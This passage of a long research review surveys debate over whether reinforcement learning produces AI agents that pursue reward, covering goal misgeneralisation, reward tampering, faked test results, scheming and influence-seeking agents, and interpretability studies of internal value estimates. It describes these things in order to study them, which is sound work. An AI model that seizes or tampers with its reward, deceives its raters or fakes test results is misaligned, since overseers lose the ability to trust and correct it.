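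Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested distinguishing what the training algorithm optimises from what the resulting policy optimises. The algorithm in the worked example adjusts θ to raise the average reward, so it optimises reward in the ordinary sense. The policy only turns θ into probabilities. Ngo expected most researchers in the field to give sensible answers if asked about each separately, and he thought Turner's title blurred the distinction.

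Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who had helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), objected that Turner's point was not new. The paper distinguishes the "base objective" that training optimises for from the "mesa-objective" that a trained system may pursue. Hubinger said the paper stated explicitly that nobody knew how to make an agent optimise a specified reward function. Turner replied that the paper still described reward as an objective, and that this encourages people to look for a reward that would be safe to maximise. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of wording, since the paper's account of deception already depended on training reinforcing whatever computations an agent has.

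Both sides agree about what an update does. Turner goes further than the 2019 paper by claiming that the trained agent is unlikely to pursue reward itself.

An experiment published in 2022 by Lauro Langosco and colleagues supports this shared view. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got the reward for touching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

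The agent had learned something close to "go right". Throughout training, running right had earned as much reward as seeking the coin, so the updates did not favour either behaviour. The result shows that training can produce a capable policy that pursues neither the designers' goal nor the reward. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent that understood what a reward is would come to pursue it, because a small network trained only on a platform game had little opportunity to learn that concept.

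### Would pursuing reward score better?

Christiano objected that Turner had overlooked a simple reason to expect reward-seeking. If a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to bring more reward than trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the system during training, should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. The two policies would earn the same reward only if trainers took extraordinary care to make reward match the task exactly.

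Turner answered that gradient descent builds on what the network is already doing. A robot that learns to leave a maze needs to distinguish exits from walls, so the updates will develop that ability. Nothing comparable would lead the updates to develop a representation of the memory location that stores the robot's reward. Christiano had asked why, on this view, the language model GPT-3 learned to process the meanings of words, since it too began without that ability. Turner replied that language models learn from text that gives the right next word every time, whereas reinforcement learning can only adjust behaviour the agent has tried.

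A small mathematical model helps to show when each of them would be right. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies a policy that can complete a task faithfully, cheat or fail. Faithful attempts succeed 80% of the time and cheating always works, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. On average, a policy-gradient update changes the θ of each action in proportion to:

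p(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

Here r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The formula favours actions that are already common as well as actions that pay well. Suppose the policy cheats 1% of the time, first as a beginner that usually fails and later as an expert that never does:

| Faithful / cheating / failing | Average reward | Push on faithful work | Push on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 1% / 69% | 0.25 | +0.165 | +0.0075 |
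| 99% / 1% / 0% | 0.802 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

Early on, training reinforces faithful work 22 times as strongly as cheating, even though cheating gets more reward. The policy would learn to do the task, as Turner expects. Once the policy almost never fails, faithful work gets slightly less reward than average, and further training makes cheating more common. In this model, continuous training on the exact average reward always ends with the policy taking the highest-reward action, as Christiano expects, although the early advantage of faithful work delays this.

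Real training uses a limited number of trials. An update can't strengthen an action the policy hasn't tried, and the policy will probably never try an action with a probability of one in a billion. Geodesic also found that when training used few trials and large steps, chance early on could determine which solution the policy learned. The model has only three actions and one task, and cheating in it doesn't necessarily mean that the agent cares about reward, so it clarifies the argument but doesn't measure anything about real systems.

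How often the task and the reward diverge also matters. Byrnes described an agent that comes to want the task completed during its first few examples, while reward and task still coincide. If it becomes clever enough to understand its situation before they diverge, it may avoid the experiences that would change its aim. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion of *Reward is not the optimization target*, found this plausible if the only way to get unearned reward was to seize control of the reward, but less so if reward always differed slightly from the task. For example, an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do a little better by working out what its raters would like best.

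Byrnes answered that other features of training could outweigh a small difference in reward. For example, many training methods favour simpler networks, and doing the task might be a simpler aim than getting reward. That is possible, but anyone who argues this can no longer claim that reward-seeking has no advantage. Human ratings contain many small errors of the kind Finnveden described, so Christiano's argument is stronger for agents trained on ratings than for a robot whose counter is almost never wrong.

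### Agents that plan

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, starts with an agent that plans over the long term and learns its goal from the rewards it observes. In the paper's main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that rates how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as depending either on what the box displays or on what the camera sees.

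To find out which explanation is right, the agent could hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it thinks the two explanations are equally likely, honest work yields a reward of 0.6 a step, and 100 steps remain after the test. The agent gives up at most 0.6 in reward by running the test. If the camera explanation is right, holding up the paper from then on gains an extra 0.4 a step, or 40 in all, so the expected gain is 20. The agent runs the test, receives a reward of 1, and learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. It then has a reason to protect the camera from anyone who might take the paper away.

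Cohen and colleagues' conclusion assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, and roughly rational in weighing the benefits and drawbacks of learning. It also assumes that the agent is not strongly biased towards the explanation its designers intended, and that the test takes little effort. Their further conclusion, that the agent would probably defeat human attempts to stop it, assumes that it has many actions available and that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents whenever winning is possible.

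Turner viewed the paper as a very strong version of the claim that policies maximise reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. That seems a fair description of where the argument begins, since an agent that makes plans to obtain what its reward measures is already close to a reward maximiser. The assumption about bias is also questionable. The CoinRun agent in effect had a strong bias towards running right, and another agent might be biased towards the intended goal. The argument does work for a planner like AIXI. Turner accepted in 2022 that AIXI would wirehead, but he denied that real training tends towards AIXI.

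Several critics disagreed with him about which training algorithms can produce an agent that pursues reward. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that a model-free algorithm can itself produce a policy that tracks reward. His example in *When is reward ever the optimization target* is a choice between two levers, where the left pays 1 and the right pays 0. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the payoffs switch after training has stopped, it keeps pulling the left lever indefinitely.

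Suppose the engineers use the same algorithm on a network with a memory, feed it the history of its rewards, and switch the payoffs from time to time during training. When the payoffs switch after training, the network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times without reward, then changes to the other lever, even though nobody has updated it. It has learned to treat a run of zeros as evidence that the payoffs have switched.

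In this example, the engineers made reward an input to the network's choice, so a model-free training method doesn't guarantee a policy that ignores reward. The example can't show whether the network would pass Turner's test, because its whole task is to pull the lever that pays. The test would require it to choose between the lever that really pays and a false signal of payment. Gwern also notes that a one-line rule that switches levers when recent rewards are low could replace the network, so responding to reward doesn't require a plan to obtain it.

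Wei Dai suggested that a curious agent that receives its reward as an input might come to pursue that reward. It could notice the reward, see that its own behaviour affects it, and ask whether raising it would be a good idea. Even if the agent answered no, a slight change towards yes would increase its reward, so training might make that change. Pope replied that the training algorithm can't look ahead and would strengthen the answer yes only if the agent sometimes gave it. Dai presented his scenario as a possibility worth attention, and Turner conceded that he had been wrong to suggest that people needn't consider it.

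Gwern's other example is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves. A neural network estimates how promising each position is, and the search extends those estimates to later positions. Turner argued that the system as a whole needn't pursue the reward, because much of its skill comes from estimates it learned earlier. Gwern answered that a longer search corrects errors in the estimates and, given enough time, finds the game's true results. Such programs give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, because a win counts the same whatever the margin.

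Gwern seems right that AlphaZero pursues winning rather than some rough substitute such as capturing pieces. But its search applies the rules of the game to imagined positions, and no imagined move can change the memory that holds the result. In this respect AlphaZero resembles Dewey's observation-utility maximiser. A commenter on a later model of reward-seeking pointed out that whether an agent plans is a separate question from whether it treats its reward system as something its plans could alter.

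Another participant, Jacob Cannell, challenged one of Turner's examples. Turner imagined an agent that had been rewarded for raspberries in training and could now enter a maze for a blueberry that would give it 100 times the reward. The agent stays out because it foresees that getting the blueberry would make it care about blueberries. Cannell argued that an agent able to predict how a reward would affect its training could also predict the reward, and would go and collect it. He expected EfficientZero, a planning algorithm, to do so. Turner's agent needs both foresight and a learned aim that differs from the reward, and planning alone doesn't provide such an aim.

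Byrnes thought reinforcement-learning agents varied too much to generalise about. For the planning agents that interested him most, he would have weakened Turner's claim from "won't try to maximise reward" to "won't necessarily try to".

The neuroscientist Seth Herd argued that a model-based agent will maximise reward if it chooses actions by their estimated total future reward and is clever enough to estimate it well. He thought people do this too, though badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. Herd suggested that they refuse because the thought of abandoning their families is vivid enough to outweigh the pleasure they predict. Another commenter replied that many very rational people knowingly put other things above their own pleasure.

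Herd's claim about agents follows almost directly from his description of how they choose, so it is safe, but it doesn't show that training will produce such agents. His claim about people is much less certain, and he admitted that he didn't know how to test it.

### What a language model already knows

Turner revised part of his argument in 2025. He had assumed that an agent would form its main aims early in training, before it knew anything about reward, much as children come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Thoughts about reward would then arise too late to become its main motive.

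Language models don't fit this account. Before any training by reward, they learn to predict text, some of which discusses reward and AI systems that pursue it. A model can therefore produce the thought "this answer would get a high reward" from the start of reward training. If the answer does get a high reward, the update can strengthen that thought along with the answer. So Turner's description of how updates work supports the possibility he had doubted, that training by reward could produce an agent that pursues reward. He noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed the effect of training on text first, and he has since said that he didn't understand language models well enough to see it.

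He also gave other reasons for now thinking reward-seeking more likely. Models may have learned from their training data that clever AI systems always chase reward, and may chase it because they have learned to identify themselves as clever AI systems. He had also come to think it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner still stands by his central claims. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He says a published result would prove him wrong if it showed a system that, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task. The system must do this without being instructed or specifically trained to maximise reward, and it must try to influence the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving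 whoever assigns the reward.

The last condition excludes specification gaming, such as a program that contains the expected answers to its tests and doesn't solve the problem. Turner says his essay was never about such behaviour, and most of it does concern the reward signal itself. But his 2022 definition was broader than his 2025 test. He had defined a reward optimiser as a model that chooses reward without the completed task, and a model that reliably faked test results when it could have solved the problem would meet that definition. People who cite such behaviour against Turner are therefore using his original wording, even if it misses what he meant.

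### Other aims that earn the same reward

If training can produce reward-seeking because it earns a high reward in every task, it can produce other aims for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Alex Mallen) describes a family of agents whose aims are closely tied to how training selects behaviour, such as getting reward on the current task.

An agent might instead seek the return on its current action, the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. Basic policy-gradient training strengthens an action in proportion to its return. When the only reward comes at the end of a task and isn't discounted, every action taken during the task has the same return, and seeking return leads to the same behaviour as seeking total reward. The two can differ when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the agent can have 1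 now or 1.05 at the next step. Waiting gives more total reward, but its return is 0.945, so an agent that seeks return takes the 1 now.

A third possible aim is to influence how the AI behaves once developers deploy it. An agent with this aim would give up reward if that made developers more likely to keep the agent. Mallen distinguishes such influence-seekers from schemers, which want influence as a means to some further goal. A schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its goal. Mallen suggests that training might gradually remove this reasoning if the reasoning never changes what the agent does.

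These differences affect whether developers would notice. Mallen describes an "honest test", where developers truthfully give an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container. An agent that cares only about its present reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers to discard it afterwards, while an influence-seeker has a reason to hold back. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. If developers train away every agent that fails, they may be left with influence-seekers or with agents that don't believe the offer.

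Mallen treats all of these as idealised cases and considers it far from certain that any will arise. The argument still weakens the inference that training by reward produces an agent that pursues reward, because the same reasoning supports several aims. It is less reassuring than Turner's version, since some of the alternatives are harder to detect and might also lead an AI to try to take power.

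Geodesic's equations show that when two motives earn the same reward, training might favour the one the policy already acts on more often. Suppose a policy acts on a wish to help in 30% of its attempts and on a wish for reward in 10%, and each earns a reward of 1. The other 60% fail and earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The update raises the logit for the wish to help by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the logit for the wish for reward by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With a step size of 1, the ratio of their frequencies rises from 3 to about 3.4. This ratio keeps rising as long as some attempts still fail.

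The two motives produce identical behaviour throughout training but may produce very different behaviour in a new situation. In this model, what the AI was like before training by reward largely determines which motive it ends up with. The model treats motives as separate items with definite probabilities, which may not describe what happens inside a language model.

### When would reward-seeking take over?

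*Physics of RL* (2026) models the competition between reasoning about reward and skills that work only in one kind of task. It counts a system as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means. This is a looser definition than Turner's. In each task, the expected reward is:

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, s is the average reward of attempts that do, and l is the average reward of attempts that don't. The skill gap is s − l. Training can change all three, and it improves each skill faster the more often the system uses it.

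Suppose a system initially reasons about reward with probability p = 0.001, and succeeds at its task with probability s = 0.6 when it does and l = 0.4 when it relies on task-specific skill alone. If all three quantities are equally easy to train, the push towards more reasoning about reward is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0002. The push towards better task-specific skill is (1 − p) × l(1 − l), or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times as strong. The system soon becomes good at the task without reasoning about reward, so the gap between the two success rates closes before that reasoning can spread.

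The result can be different with many kinds of task. If reasoning about reward carries over fully between tasks, a thousand tasks all push in the same direction, and the total comes to about 0.2. Task-specific skills that don't carry over still get only 0.24 each. The model therefore suggests that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be before it wins, and this relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

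The post reports similar results from simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying similarity. The number of tasks needed has little meaning, because the scale was adjusted to make different versions comparable. The pattern also depends on assuming that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills.

Some of the other assumptions are unrealistic, as the post acknowledges: that every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, that the effects of different tasks add up, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that is thinking about reward. Correcting the last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. One commenter objected that the model also ignores the difficulty of learning. If reasoning about reward is useful only to an agent that already has the ordinary skill, training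 might just develop that skill further.

The post proposes testing the model on small language models where researchers can set the skill gap and measure how far each kind of reasoning carries over. The comparison would have to include general skills unrelated to reward. As the same commenter noted, arithmetic probably carries over well too, so varied training might strengthen general problem-solving instead of reward-seeking.

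## Must a utility maximiser contain a component that evaluates its goals?

An agent can behave exactly like a utility maximiser without containing a component that evaluates its goal. Engineers build such a component into a diamond robot that follows Dewey's formula, but nobody builds one into a trained network. People who argue about whether training makes an agent pursue diamonds or reward usually assume that the agent contains both a goal and a component that measures progress towards it.

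### What the representation theorems prove

Economists often describe people as maximising utility without claiming that they calculate anything. They can do so because of representation theorems, the best known of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

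- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third outcome replaces part of each.

For any such agent, there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of U. The agent's choices determine U except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

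An observer can work out U from choices alone. Suppose a robot prefers diamonds to sapphires and sapphires to glass. The observer sets U(diamond) to 1 and U(glass) to 0, then offers the robot a choice between a guaranteed sapphire and a lottery that gives a diamond with probability p and glass otherwise. If the robot is indifferent when p is 0.6, then U(sapphire) is 0.6. The observer can now predict that the robot will prefer an even chance of a diamond or a sapphire, which has an expected utility of 0.8, to a 70% chance of a diamond and a 30% chance of glass, which has an expected utility of 0.7.

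Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for agents that are not told the probabilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that Savage's theorem fits both a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent's choices. They add that it may be possible to fit both to a policy that picks actions at random, even though such a policy requires no knowledge of the world.

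The theorems therefore show how someone can describe an agent, whatever produces its choices. Suppose engineers give a robot a table with three entries: take a diamond over a sapphire, a sapphire over glass, and a diamond over glass. A utility function that assigns 2 to a diamond, 1 to a sapphire and 0 to glass predicts every choice, but the robot contains none of these numbers and has no evaluator to protect or tamper with.

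The difference would show if someone damaged the robot. If they reversed the last entry in the table, the robot would take glass over a diamond but make its other choices as before, so its preferences would be circular. In a robot that stores a utility for each stone and compares them, raising the number for glass above the number for diamonds can't make the preferences circular. Until the damage, the same description fits both robots, although table entries cause one robot's choices and a comparison of stored utilities causes the other's.

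Tables also grow quickly. A table of every pair from a thousand kinds of stone needs 499,500 entries, whereas a robot that stored a utility for each kind would need only a thousand numbers. An agent with limited memory that faces many choices is therefore more likely to contain something like stored utilities. This is a reason to expect an evaluator in a capable agent, but it rests on limits on memory and does not follow from either theorem.

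### Why a utility function is cheap

The four conditions do rule out some behaviour when the outcomes are things like stones. A robot that pays a little to swap glass for a sapphire, the sapphire for a diamond and the diamond for glass will go round in circles losing money, and no utility function over stones fits it. But if U can depend on the whole history, including the robot's actions, some utility function always fits. For any policy that picks one definite action in each situation, define:

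U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy picks, and 0 otherwise

For a given policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to following the policy and 0 to any departure from it. The robot that swaps stones in circles maximises the function defined this way for its own policy, and so does a robot that only spins on the spot. A policy that acts at random maximises a constant utility function, since every policy scores the same under it.

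We can write this function down only if we already know the policy, so we can't use it to predict anything new. It also doesn't support Omohundro's argument that utility maximisers will protect their utility functions. If someone reprogrammed the spinning robot to roll forwards, the resulting history would score 0 by the old function, but the robot wouldn't resist, because it can't predict or score that history. Omohundro's argument applies only to agents that make such comparisons, or at least behave in new situations as though they did.

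MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of how strongly a system pursues goals has to exclude functions like this one. Their method lets researchers choose which facts the utility function may depend on, so that researchers can leave out the system's own actions. Another option would be to penalise complicated utility functions.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

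Their measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. It smells where the cheese is and goes one way. To measure how far the mouse is pursuing cheese, a researcher would:

1. Assign a utility of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.
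2. Predict the behaviour of cheese-seekers of every level of skill, using p(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). A β of 0 means moving at random, and a higher β means more reliable success.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse does, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gave to each of the mouse's moves.
4. Subtract the same average for random guessing, which is log ½, or −0.69.

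For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69, because their behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

A mouse that always turns left scores 0 because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict its behaviour, even though that behaviour is perfectly predictable. If the researcher had let the utility function depend on the mouse's own movements, the mouse would have scored the full 0.69 for a preference for turning left. For the same reason, it is pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

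MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one side. Scores fell as the policies became more random. Scores also fell as the target area grew, even for optimal policies, because many policies reach an easy target, so reaching one is weak evidence of aiming at it. The experiments were small, and the method requires running different policies in the agent's environment. A system can also score low because nobody thought to test for the goal it pursues.

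One of their theorems applies to the diamond robot. If an agent's decisions can affect a later quantity only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate quantity as for pursuing the later one. As long as the robot can't rig its counter, its actions affect the reading only through the number of diamonds. A robot that maximises readings will therefore score at least as high for pursuing diamonds as for pursuing readings. The theorem stops applying once the robot can reach the wiring, because its actions can then affect the reading in another way.

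The score also depends only on what the agent does, so a mouse that looks up its moves in a table gets the same 0.69 as one that imagines both ends of the corridor and compares them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals might identify its goals more reliably, but in 2024 they considered such methods to be at an early stage.

### What a capable agent has to encode

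We can also go beyond the representation theorems by assuming that the agent is good at many tasks. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that anything able to control a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller follows a deterministic policy, which could mean always doing the same thing.

Their own theorem concerns an agent that someone can instruct to achieve any of a large set of goals. A goal can have up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state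 to another, with an error of at most:

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a press produces a diamond 70% of the time, and a robot is about to run it ten times. The researcher tells the robot to produce either at most k diamonds or more than k, and to commit to one of these beforehand by pushing a red or a blue button. The chance of more than six diamonds is 0.65, so when k is 6 a competent robot commits to "more". The chance of more than seven is 0.38, so when k is 7 it commits to "at most". The researcher can infer from where the robot switches that the press works about seven times in ten, without looking inside the robot or watching the press.

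Longer goals give better estimates. If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the maximum error is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 steps must still encode P to within 0.07.

The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules never change. The theorem does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a model from such an agent's policy. They also tested a version of the extraction method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as they learned to handle longer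 goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to the conditions in its title and to less general agents.

If the counter's wiring is part of the environment, a sufficiently capable diamond robot's policy will encode what happens when the robot rewires it. Whether the robot makes diamonds or rigs the counter still depends on its goal. In the theorem, someone else gives the agent its goal as an instruction. The agent must act differently for different instructions, but the proof doesn't require any part of it to compute how well an instruction is being met.

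The theorem also holds regardless of how the agent works. It would apply even to a huge table that listed a good action for every situation and goal, because a researcher could recover the probabilities from the table's entries. "Contain" here means that the policy determines the model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

They compare their method with planning, which works out a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a model. Their method works out a model from a policy and a goal. Someone who observes only the policy knows neither the goal nor the model, and can often explain the same action by a strange goal or by a mistaken belief. To find a component that evaluates goals, researchers have to examine the agent's internal workings.

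### Coherent preferences in language models

Language models were not built to have utilities, so it is informative to check whether their choices meet the theorems' conditions. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), eliciting models' preferences and computing utilities from them. They conclude that language models have coherent value systems that emerge from training and do more than reproduce its biases.

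Coherence of this kind is harder to get than a utility function for the spinning robot. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in every possible pair drawn from ten, its 45 answers would fit a single ranking about once in ten million attempts. So if a model's answers do fit a ranking, something other than chance has to explain it.

Coherent answers need not come from a set of goals. Models learn from text that people wrote, and most people prefer health to illness and more money to less, so a model that merely predicts how a person would answer would also give fairly coherent answers. A critic could also object to making a model choose when it has no settled preference, since its answer may then depend on how the question lists the options. Both objections concern what the answers measure, not whether a utility function can summarise them.

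*Utility Engineering* also reports representations of utility inside the models. If researchers can predict a model's choices from its internal activity, that activity contains information about the choices. To conclude that the representation determines the choices, they would have to alter that activity and see the model's preferences change to match.

### Plans and value estimates inside networks

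The same distinction applies to all research of this kind. A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some fact from that list. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the fact, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

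In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its designers trained it with a model-free method and gave it no planner. The researchers used probes to find plans in the network's activity, watched the plans form, and confirmed by intervening that they affected its moves. The network began to form plans at the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computing time. The researchers describe this as the first evidence from a network's internal workings that model-free agents can learn to plan.

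The result blurs the distinction between acting from learned tendencies and predicting outcomes, since how engineers train a network doesn't determine which it will do. It is less informative about evaluators, because the planning looked like a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the solution at the same time. Such a search can stop when the two ends meet, so it needs to recognise a solution but not necessarily to score each plan.

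Other studies look for the quantities that reinforcement-learning algorithms compute. One of these is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the value function predicted:

error = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old one)

If an agent expected 5, receives 1, and now expects 6 from the next step on, the error with γ = 0.9 is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4. Because the error is positive, the agent should raise its estimate for the old situation.

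*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports quantities that resemble these errors, and others that resemble estimates of each action's value, inside Meta's Llama 3 70B as it learned simple reward tasks from examples in its prompt. Altering the features that carried these quantities changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. So in these tasks, the model appears to use value estimates that can be read out, although nobody programmed it to compute them.

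Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, find reward-related information in a small share of a model's neurons. "Value neurons" predict how well the model is likely to do from its current state, and "dopamine neurons" track the temporal-difference error at each step of a solution. The names are analogies with the brain. The value neurons carry over between datasets and models, and Xu and Yuksekgonul also report causal evidence that these neurons encode reward-related information.

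One proposal is to use the dopamine neurons to guide a search, with a program reading them and keeping the more promising continuations. The neurons would then work as an evaluator for the program. Even if this worked, it wouldn't show whether the model itself uses them to choose its words.

### A maze with neutral rewards

The most detailed study of how reward affects a network's internal estimates is *How's it going?* by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026). They trained language models to walk through a maze described in text, where each tile was one of three emoji of office items, such as a card index, chosen to have as little emotional association as possible. The researchers call the three kinds of tile Gold (a reward of 20), Mold (−10) and Path (−0.1), but the models saw only the emoji.

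Each walk lasted 15 steps. Tiles turned into Mold after a visit, so a model couldn't collect reward by stepping back and forth. A simulated wind sometimes overrode the model's move. The main model was a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The experiment included nine other models to check whether the results depended on particular choices, for example by swapping the rewarded and punished emoji, using a larger Qwen3 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, starting from a model trained only to predict text, or changing the training method.

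To find out how a trained model represented success, the researchers wrote 5,000 walks ending on each kind of tile and recorded the model's activity at the last move:

Gold vector = average activity before Gold − average activity before Mold or Path

They calculated a Mold vector in the same way. At the layer where the contrast was greatest, the two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity between −0.84 and −0.95 in the ten models (−1 means exactly opposite). Before maze training, the lowest cosine similarities were between −0.13 and −0.23.

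Those figures come from the most favourable layer, and in the main model the average over all layers was only −0.21. The formula also pushes the vectors apart, because each one subtracts activity that the other adds. When the researchers measured both against Path alone, the similarity in the main model still fell to −0.60 at the last layer, though it had been positive at every layer before training. So training made the model represent reward and punishment as opposites, but less completely than the best-layer figures suggest.

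The researchers then added the vectors to a model's activity while it did something unrelated to mazes. They mainly did this with the original models, which had never seen the maze.

| Behaviour | Adding the Mold vector | Adding the Gold vector |
|---|---|---|
| Tone when asked about its feelings or the emoji | More negative | More positive |
| Doubting its own answers to school maths problems | More often | Less often |
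| Probability it gives to its answer being correct | Lower | Higher |
| Refusing requests | More often | Less often |

Subtracting a vector had the opposite effect. In one example, a model with the Gold vector subtracted correctly calculated that some dogs would eat 147 kilograms of food in a week. It then repeatedly wrote that it had made a mistake, redid the calculation and got 147 again. Vectors extracted from models without maze training and scaled to the same strength had no such effects.

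Han and colleagues conclude that training connected the rewarded tiles to an estimate the models already had of how well things are going for them relative to their goals. They call this estimate "functional welfare" and don't claim that the models feel anything. The vectors also work in models that never entered the maze, which is good evidence that the underlying direction already existed. The researchers also followed two training runs and found that the vectors gradually became more aligned with independent measures of positive and negative evaluation as the models collected more reward.

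It is less certain that the direction represents how well the model is doing, because it might represent positive and negative sentiment in general. The researchers tested this with sentiment vectors extracted from other text, which reproduced the effects on tone, confidence and refusal but not the self-doubt in maths. Removing the sentiment component from the Gold vector left its effect on self-doubt intact. These results make it unlikely that the direction represents only sentiment, but the evidence relies heavily on self-doubt, one of the four behaviours.

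Confidence is harder to separate from success. When researchers truthfully told a model whether its answer was right, its activity shifted towards Gold after correct answers and towards Mold after wrong ones. This shift may only reflect the words "right" and "wrong". In a further test, activity differed between correct and incorrect answers even when the model had given them with similar confidence. Han and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the direction represents only confidence, but accept that it may represent both confidence and success.

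The results also call for caution because the researchers used a single training environment and only one model from outside the Qwen family. Another language model judged most of the responses, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. A second model's ratings matched the first's on 93% of refusals and 82% of cases of self-doubt, but its sentiment scores were the same only 63% of the time. Models trained only on text often became incoherent under steering, and their changes in tone and self-doubt were weaker.

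Most of the effects also appeared when the researchers trained a model on 50,000 examples of good routes instead of rewarding it, so the direction can't simply be an internal copy of the reward. It seems closer to a general assessment of success that both reward training and other kinds of training can use, although one of the two models trained on examples gave lopsided results.

This is evidence, by both standards of reading out and altering, of an internal estimate that affects behaviour. It resembles an evaluator more than anything in the Sokoban network does. But the steering tests all measured behaviour outside the maze, so they don't show that a model chooses its moves by comparing how well each would score. The steered models also acted as though things had already gone well or badly, rather than acting to raise the estimate. To test whether the estimate guides choices, researchers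 could alter it while a model is choosing between moves. To test whether the model pursues a high estimate, they would have to offer it an action that raises the estimate without leading to Gold.

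## Do trained language models act on what they believe is rewarded?

A network can contain an estimate of its own success without acting to raise it, so researchers have to examine a language model's choices to learn what it pursues. Those choices rarely settle the question either. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts names, and the grader (the automated process that scores the model's answers) rewards programs that sort correctly. A model whose goal is to help the user and a model whose only goal is the grader's approval would both write a correct program, so researchers can't tell them apart with tasks like this, however many they set.

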